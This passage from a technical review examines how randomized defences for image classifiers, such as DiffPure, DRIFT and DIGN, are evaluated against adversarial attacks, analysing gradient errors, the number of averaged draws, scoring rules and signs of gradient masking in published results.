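
- **Time steps.** Rounding could make the backward pass evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass. On one test image, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself at DiffPure's usual setting.
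- **Guidance.** In GDMP and other purifiers that steer denoising towards the input, earlier code ignored the gradient that flows through this steering.
- **Mismatched steps.** DiffHammer's code ran the purifier in fine steps but differentiated as if it had taken coarse ones.

They also changed the code to process many draws in parallel. On one other image, the variation between averaged gradients kept falling noticeably up to about 64 draws, well above the usual 10 or 20.

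They add a theorem whose proof shows that gradients through the purifier let an attacker steer its output. The proof does not estimate how far accuracy can fall. The theorem as stated claims more than this, that an attack through the purifier optimises the diffusion model's weights, but those weights do not change during an attack.

The corrections made little difference to DiffPure's accuracy in the test with one fresh draw. It was 48.05%, compared with 48.28% under an earlier attack with surrogate gradients and the 45.83% that Li and colleagues measured. But the new attack used 1,280 gradients per image (10 steps of 128 draws) instead of the usual 4,000.

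Kassis and colleagues claim a larger improvement, from 62.11% to 48.05%, and attribute it to faulty gradients in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. Better gradients explain at most about one point of it, because *Towards Understanding* had already reported 55.96% with a short PGD attack and 48.93% with 200 steps and 20 draws. The 62.11% came from the version of AutoAttack that stops at the first draw that happens to succeed.

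### How much came from the changed test?

With one draw per image, the share of errors over a whole test set is an unbiased estimate of the average p, although each draw gives very little information about p for its own image. Kassis and colleagues call such tests "statistically invalid". The average p does not measure how often an attacker who can try again will succeed, and this is the stronger objection to single-draw tests.

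They therefore ran AutoAttack for up to 100 steps with corrected gradients and used the other two tests, on 256 images and a larger classifier. The table shows the effects of the gradients and the test separately.

| What changed (DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate to corrected gradients, one fresh draw | 48.28% | 48.05% |
| Surrogate to corrected gradients, majority of 10 | 43.75% | 39.45% |
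| DiffHammer's own code to corrected code, any of 10 | 22.66% | 10.16% |
| Majority of 10 to any of 10, corrected gradients throughout | 39.45% | 17.19% |

The corrections changed the result by zero to four points compared with a properly implemented surrogate, and by about 12 points compared with DiffHammer's code, though the two studies used different images. Changing the test while keeping the same gradients changed the result by 22 points. Most of the difference between the familiar 46–48% and the headline figure of 17.19% therefore comes from counting any error as a success.

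Kassis and colleagues also list 35.16% as the result with one draw, which would make the effect of changing the test look smaller. But it is unclear whether that figure describes a single draw, because they list the same figure for a run that counted any error in 20 final draws as a success. The two corresponding figures for GDMP are also identical, at 8.59%.

The gradients mattered much more for purifiers that rely on guidance. MimicDiffusion, a 2024 defence, generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. When the attack included gradients through the guidance, robust accuracy fell from the reported 92.67% to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 draws, and to 2.73% when a single misclassified draw out of 128 counted as a success. A majority vote does not make the attacker's task especially easy, so most of the drop to 25.78% must have come from the gradients.

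The corrected code also allowed a fairer test of DiffHammer's selection. On DiffPure, DiffHammer reduced robust accuracy to 10.16% under any-of-10, compared with 17.19% for the ordinary attack, but under majority voting the two were almost equal, at 38.28% and 39.45%. On GDMP, DiffHammer did worse under majority voting, leaving robust accuracy at 25.39%, compared with 16.8% for the ordinary attack. Kassis and colleagues conclude that selection is unnecessary and can do harm. The results fit the narrower conclusion that concentrating on vulnerable draws can help an attacker who needs one error but may not help one who needs a majority.

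These figures may share DiffHammer's bias, since the attack checks for success at every step and stops at the first success. If an image has an error rate of 30%, the chance of six or more errors in ten draws is 5%, but the chance of getting that result at least once in 100 checks is 99%.

Kassis and colleagues found an attack that cut DiffPure's accuracy to about 3%, even under a majority vote over 128 draws. The attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It limits these changes by a measure of visual similarity rather than to 8/255 per pixel, so its success doesn't show how robust DiffPure is within the usual budget.

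### The case for the defences

Defenders can best answer the known-randomness experiment by arguing that real attackers must choose one perturbation before the model draws its noise. Under that rule, the result for DiffPure has been fairly stable. Four studies with different gradient code, using 1,280 to 4,000 gradients per image, measured 45.83% to 48.93%. DiffHammer's 42.54% is lower, but the repeated checks may explain some of the difference.

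The any-of-N test also counts errors that no attacker caused. In DiffHammer's experiments, DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked images fell from 90.98% to 76.56% when a single error in ten draws counted as a failure. An accuracy of 22.66% under attack should therefore be compared with 76.56%. Kassis and colleagues instead compare their any-of-10 results with clean accuracy from a single draw, which makes the attack look more damaging than it was.

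A defender can respond to resubmission by limiting attempts or by voting. With a vote over 128 draws, DiffPure kept 47.72% accuracy, even though the attack also averaged 128 draws per step. On an A100 GPU, purifying an image took 5.3 seconds for a single run, 6.5 seconds for ten runs and 26.5 seconds for 128 runs in parallel.

Combining many draws may protect a model even when the attacker knows its random values. If a defence averages its scores over 128 draws and the attacker knows all of them, the best possible rise in the expected loss for the pixel with a mean gradient of 0.1 is about 0.11ε, compared with 0.80ε for a single known draw and 0.10ε for secret values. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* offers some experimental support, since a perturbation computed against 128 known sets of noise raised the loss much less than one computed against a single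 known set. That test followed one-step directions on 128 images, so an iterative attack might have done better.

A defence that averages this many draws is nearly deterministic, as Wang and colleagues note about majority voting, so a designer has to compare it with ordinary deterministic models, and so far it does worse. In the DiffHammer experiments, the adversarially trained classifier alone kept 60.0% accuracy, about 12 points more than DiffPure with 128 votes, and needed one forward pass per image.

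## 2025–2026: defences whose gradients disagree from draw to draw

Two recent defences, *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) and *DIGN* (Ye and colleagues), predict from a single draw instead of averaging many, which makes a model nearly deterministic. They make the gradients of different draws point in unrelated directions, so the mean gradient is short and hard to estimate. Bender and colleagues and Lee and colleagues had tried this with Bayesian networks in 2020 and 2021, whereas *DRIFT* and *DIGN* add small trained components to an existing classifier. Both papers report high robust accuracy. They also report how accuracy changed as the attacker averaged more draws, which helps show how much of the robustness comes from noise in the attack.

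### DRIFT: four filters trained to disagree

DRIFT puts a small filter in front of a pretrained ImageNet classifier, which stays unchanged. For each prediction, it picks one of four filters at random. Each filter passes the image through two small convolutional layers and adds the result to the original image.

Guesmi and Shafique define the "gradient consensus" of two filters as the squared cosine between the loss gradients that pass through them. Training keeps predictions correct on clean images and on adversarial images made against the classifier alone. Two further losses penalise consensus, one between the derivatives of the filters alone and one between the derivatives of each filter combined with the classifier. These two losses account for nearly all of the measured robustness. Under an adaptive attack at 4/255, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 kept 56.74% accuracy with them and 8.47%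 without them.

The theory behind DRIFT covers an attacker who makes a perturbation on one filter and tries it on another. Guesmi and Shafique claim that the chance of success is at most proportional to the consensus, which uses the squared cosine. Their proof is only a sketch, and in its main step the loss rises in proportion to the cosine, not its square. At a cosine of 0.1, the consensus therefore understates the effect tenfold.

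An attacker who uses EOT, however, can target all four filters by following their average gradient. Suppose the four gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another. Their average is half as long as each of them and has a cosine of 0.5 with each. A step along the average therefore raises the loss on every filter, at half the rate of an equally long step along that filter's own gradient. To a first approximation, the attacker needs a perturbation twice as large. This gives the model some protection, but a single perturbation may still work against all four filters.

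### What more draws did to DRIFT

Guesmi and Shafique attacked the ViT-B/16 version with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. The table shows robust accuracy.

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws | Drop from 5 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% | 5.82 points |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% | 13.76 |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% | 19.05 |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% | 19.04 |

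At 8/255, accuracy halved as the number of draws rose from 5 to 20. Of that loss, 6.34 points came between 10 and 20 draws, so the attack was still improving when the test stopped. The differences are all multiples of 1/189, up to rounding, so the test set probably had 189 images, and 6.34 points would be 12 of them.

The paper's main adaptive results used five draws. On this network at 4/255, the difference in results between 5 and 20 draws is larger than the gap between many competing defences. The paper also highlights a BPDA attack that replaces the filters with the identity on the backward pass. That attack was weaker than plain EOT on all four networks, as expected, because the filters have exact gradients and BPDA discards them.

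Even 20 random draws are an inefficient way to attack four filters. If the model picks each filter equally often, the attacker can compute one gradient through each and average them to get the exact mean gradient. Five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time. Over 40 steps, the exact attack would need 160 gradients per image, compared with 200 for the five-draw attack. Guesmi and Shafique do not report such a test, which would separate the effect of noisy gradient estimates from any robustness the filters themselves add.

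They do report a check for masked gradients, which compares the computed slope of the loss in a random direction with the slope measured between two nearby points. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they considered small, but it was at least as large as the typical slope. The gradient's median length was 1.67, so for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the slope in a random direction is typically about 0.004. The check also used the same random values at both points, so it could not detect disagreement between draws.

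### DIGN: adapters trained under noise

DIGN starts from a network that already has some robustness. Its main version uses a wide residual network that Ye and colleagues trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. They then freeze this network and build the defence in three parts:

- **Noise.** The model adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the image, about three times the budget of 8/255.
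- **Adapters.** Before each activation function, a tiny network adjusts the incoming value. Each of the 3,600 channels has its own adapter, and together they add about 6% to the number of parameters. They initially output zero, so the network's behaviour does not change until training begins.
- **Filtering.** After training, 50 passes of a bilateral filter smooth the noisy image. This filter averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, which removes fine noise but keeps edges.

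The adapters train on images attacked with ten steps of four draws each. Unlike DRIFT, DIGN has no loss that promotes divergent gradients, but its gradients still diverge.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, using AutoAttack's random mode for versions with noise. The last column gives the mean cosine similarity between the gradients of two draws, where Ye and colleagues measured it.

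| Version | Robust accuracy | Mean cosine between draws |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES network alone | 46.99% | – |
| Noise added, no adapters | 39.04% | 0.429 |
| Adapters, no noise | 45.45% | – |
| Noise and adapters, whole network trained from scratch | 45.95% | 0.507 |
| DIGN without the filter | 69.99% | 0.00095 |
| DIGN without the filter, noise removed at test time | 37.38% | – |
| Full DIGN | 76.11% | – |

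The attack lowered the full model's accuracy by only about six points, from 82.31% without an attack. Robust accuracy also rose on CIFAR-100, from 23.20% to 46.16%.

Only the version with scattered gradients is much more robust than the baseline. Its gradients from different draws are close to unrelated. Their mean absolute cosine was 0.020, while two random directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would average 0.014.

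Without noise at test time, the adapted network does worse under attack than the network it came from. It still classified 81.90% of unattacked images correctly, so the drop is not simply a failure on clean inputs. The adapters seem to have made the underlying function easier to attack, while the fresh noise hides that weakness or averages it out. If the noise only hides a useful direction, enough draws will reveal it, but no number of draws will help the attacker much if averaging makes the expected loss flat.

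### How many draws would an attack on DIGN need?

The cosine formula from 2017–2018 gives a rough answer. If c is the mean cosine between two draws and the gradients have similar lengths, then

V/‖μ‖² ≈ 1/c − 1

This ratio is about 1.3 for noise alone and 1,050 for DIGN without its filter. An average of m draws reaches a cosine of 0.9 with the mean gradient when

m ≈ (V/‖μ‖²) / (1/0.9² − 1)

That comes to about 6 draws for noise alone and about 4,500 for DIGN, but Ye and colleagues' published sampling curve stops at 30.

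The next table shows the effect at each step. The last column gives the average long-run shift in the right direction for steps of 2 levels and a limit of 8, using the one-pixel calculation from 2017–2018 with DIGN's ratio.

| Draws per step | Cosine, noise alone | Cosine, DIGN unfiltered | Pixel shift at DIGN's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 1.4 levels |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
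| 30 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 7.5 |
| 4,500 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 8.0 |

With the 20 draws of the main evaluation, the estimate would point about 82 degrees away from the mean gradient.

These are rough estimates derived from the published cosines, and Ye and colleagues do not make them. The cosines come from 100 images and from the model without its filter, so the full defence could need more draws or fewer. Averaging over images can also mislead. If a tenth of the images accounted for all of the alignment, about 440 draws would be enough for those images, and the rest would have no mean gradient to find. An attack can also succeed without a cosine of 0.9 at every step, since taking many small steps averages out the noise too. The figure of 4,500 suggests that 30 draws are far too few to settle the matter, but it doesn't establish how many an attack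 would need.

Such a test is feasible. A 20-step attack with 4,500 draws per step would take 90,000 gradients per image, or 45 million for 500 images. A gradient takes a few times as much computation as a prediction. Ye and colleagues also ran Square, AutoAttack's random search, on their 9,000 test images with up to 5,000 queries per image and 20 predictions per query, which allows up to 900 million predictions.

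### The evidence in DIGN's favour

Scattered gradients can make a model harder to attack, as the first-order bounds for shared and separate perturbations show. At DIGN's ratio, the mean gradient is about 3% as long as a typical single-draw gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, even an attacker with unlimited draws would raise the expected loss at about 3% of the rate that an attacker who knew the noise in advance could achieve. Whether this makes DIGN more robust than the TRADES network depends on the length of the single-draw gradients, which the cosines don't measure. If DIGN's single-draw gradients are 30 times as long as the TRADES network's gradients, the advantage disappears.

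The full defence also lost little accuracy as the number of draws rose. Without the filter, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD fell from 74.90% with five draws to 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30. With the filter, it fell only from 80.49% with five draws to 79.67% with 30, and hardly changed after ten.

Two other attacks avoided noisy gradients. Accuracy was 75.69% under Square and 75.81% under a BPDA attack. The BPDA attack computed the perturbation with the noise switched off, treating the filter as the identity on the backward pass, then applied it to the complete random model. Ye and colleagues regard the agreement between these results, and the similar AutoAttack figure, as further support for the defence.

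Under the same scoring, which averages over 16 fresh draws, PGD left accuracy at 79.57% using 400 exact gradients per image. The BPDA attack lowered it almost four points further with 20 approximate gradients. Square, a random search, also beat PGD, which is one of the symptoms of masking that Athalye and colleagues listed, although Square used far more computation here. The AutoAttack figure of 76.11% is not directly comparable because it counts errors that occurred during the attack, some of which came from unlucky draws.

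The BPDA result is not strong evidence that the defence is near its limit, either. Its gradients had no noise, but they came from the network without noise, and a perturbation that works on that network may not work on the average over noisy images.

### What a flat curve can mean

A curve of accuracy against draws flattens when the estimated gradient is close to the mean gradient, because extra draws then change the estimate little. Evaluators usually hope to see this flattening, called saturation. If noise is the only problem, saturation should occur within about 20 draws, according to the table above.

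The curve can also be flat because every point on it uses too few draws. Accuracy changes only when an image crosses a decision boundary. In the pixel calculation, suppose the model misclassifies an image only after its pixels shift by 6 levels on average. Going from 5 to 30 draws raises the shift from 1.4 to 3.3 levels, so the model still classifies the image correctly, as it would with 100 draws. Accuracy would fall only between 100 and 1,000 draws, so a curve that stopped at 30 would look saturated.

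The PGD curve for the filtered version of DIGN levels off near 80%, but Square and BPDA both reached about 76%, so the plateau reflects that particular PGD attack rather than a lower limit on robustness. A better attack could lower robustness further.

An evaluator can tell the two cases apart without running a full attack. The simplest way is to compute two independent averages of m draws on the same image and measure the cosine between them. Its expected value is roughly

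1 / (1 + V/(m‖μ‖²))

With 30 draws, this value is about 0.96 for noise alone and 0.03 for unfiltered DIGN. A value near 1 means the estimate is stable, so a flat curve probably reflects saturation, while a value near 0 means the attacker is following mostly noise. The measurement needs only 60 gradients per image and would be most useful on the filtered model, for which Ye and colleagues published no cosines.

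If the averages disagree, the next step is to run the attack with several hundred or several thousand draws on a few hundred images. A long attack with small steps or momentum would test whether the noise averages out across steps instead. Larger perturbation budgets would also help. A budget that allows any image must reduce robust accuracy to the level of guessing or lower, so if PGD still fails there, the attack is flawed. An attacker who knows the noise values could measure how much of the protection depends on keeping them secret, as in the experiments on diffusion purification.

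Agreement between the averages would rule out sampling noise as the reason an attack failed, but it would not prove robustness. The attack could still have failed because of poor local peaks, an unsuitable loss or a badly chosen step size.

### Averaging scores when gradients are unavailable

Black-box attackers face a similar problem when they average a model's output scores. The Square attack changes a random patch of the image and keeps the change if the score moves in the right direction. If the scores are random, it may keep a bad change or discard a good one. Averaging the scores from m queries divides the random part of the squared error by m, as it does for gradients.

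In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) proposed a defence that multiplies all of a model's logits by one random positive factor at each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but the reported confidence varies widely. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with Square and averaged over different numbers of queries. The table shows how often the attack succeeded for two ranges of the random factor.

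| Queries averaged | Factor from 0.5 to 10 | Factor from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.48% | 36.34% |
| 5 | 50.50% | 41.22% |
| 10 | 55.48% | 42.53% |
| 25 | 62.45% | 75.73% |
| 50 | 72.20% | 70.13% |
| 100 | 74.07% | 73.24% |

With the wider range, success rose by only 1.3 points between 5 and 10 queries, but was 33 points higher at 25. An evaluator who stopped at 10 queries might have concluded that averaging had reached its limit. The comparison is not exact, because the runs with up to 10 queries used 2,000 images and the others used 1,000, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a jump.

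A possible reason is that large factors push the top class's probability so close to 1 that the scores carry almost no information. Fewer than 1% of factors between 0.5 and 1,000 are below 10. At least one factor below 10 appears in about 5% of averages over five queries and about 21% of averages over 25.

An attacker may not need to average. The random factor multiplies every gap between logits by the same amount, so dividing one gap by another cancels it, provided that the model returns scores with enough precision. The adaptive test by Dashtbani and colleagues relied on averaging, which treats the factor as unstructured noise.

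Averaging cannot remove an error that is the same every time, as the biased BPDA gradients used against BaRT had shown. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence based on this fact. It keeps the predicted class but changes the returned probabilities so that the slope an attacker infers from them points away from the true one. Because the defence is deterministic, repeating a query returns the same misleading probabilities.

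On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, Square succeeded on 33.83% of images without averaging but only 24.04% when it averaged ten queries, presumably because the repeated queries returned identical answers and used up the limit of 1,000. An attack that reverses direction after ten steps without progress succeeded on 30.12%. Neither result is much evidence about an attacker with the model's weights, who can ignore the altered scores.

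### Small checks in other 2026 papers

Some evaluations use much smaller tests as evidence against gradient masking. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. One, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 83.5% of its tasks under a one-step attack at 8/255 but only 18.2% under ten steps of PGD. To test whether masking explained the difference, they averaged gradients over two draws and ran Square with 100 queries, and they reported the results under the heading "gradient masking refuted".

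Two draws are too few to support that conclusion. If V is 100 times ‖μ‖², a second draw raises the cosine with the mean gradient only from 0.10 to 0.14, so a noisy attack would barely improve. In this test, PGD lowered task success by a further 1.7 points on average. Averaging also narrowed the gap between the one-step attack and PGD to at most 4 points in three of four groups of tasks. If that gap was originally near the 65 points in the main results, the second draw must have made the one-step attack much stronger, which would suggest that noise did matter.

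The Square test, limited to 100 queries, left task success at 95.5%, almost the same as without an attack. This is weak evidence against severe masking, because Ye and colleagues allowed 50 times as many queries. PGD did far more damage than the one-step attack, which is better evidence because PGD usually does more damage when gradients are useful.

Habibi and colleagues ran a wider set of checks on their network of randomly started oscillators. With five draws per step, accuracy under PGD fell from 79.80% after 10 steps to 76.10% after 100, a steady decline they describe as "consistent with informative gradients". They also took it as a good sign that Square, a random-search attack, did worse than the gradient attacks, leaving accuracy at 81.81%. DIGN's results are a warning sign by the same standard.

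Habibi and colleagues' transfer attack used perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50, without any access to the oscillator network. It lowered the oscillator network's accuracy to 70.59%, about six points below the 76.63% that remained under AutoAttack's random mode. Stochastic activation pruning and the Bayesian networks of Bender and colleagues had shown the same pattern. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might reduce the accuracy further.

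Sampling noise may not be the main cause in this case. A version with fixed starting states reached 76.81% under the same evaluation protocol, nearly the same as the random version. Running all four attacks in AutoAttack's standard mode on the fixed version would test it without gradient noise.
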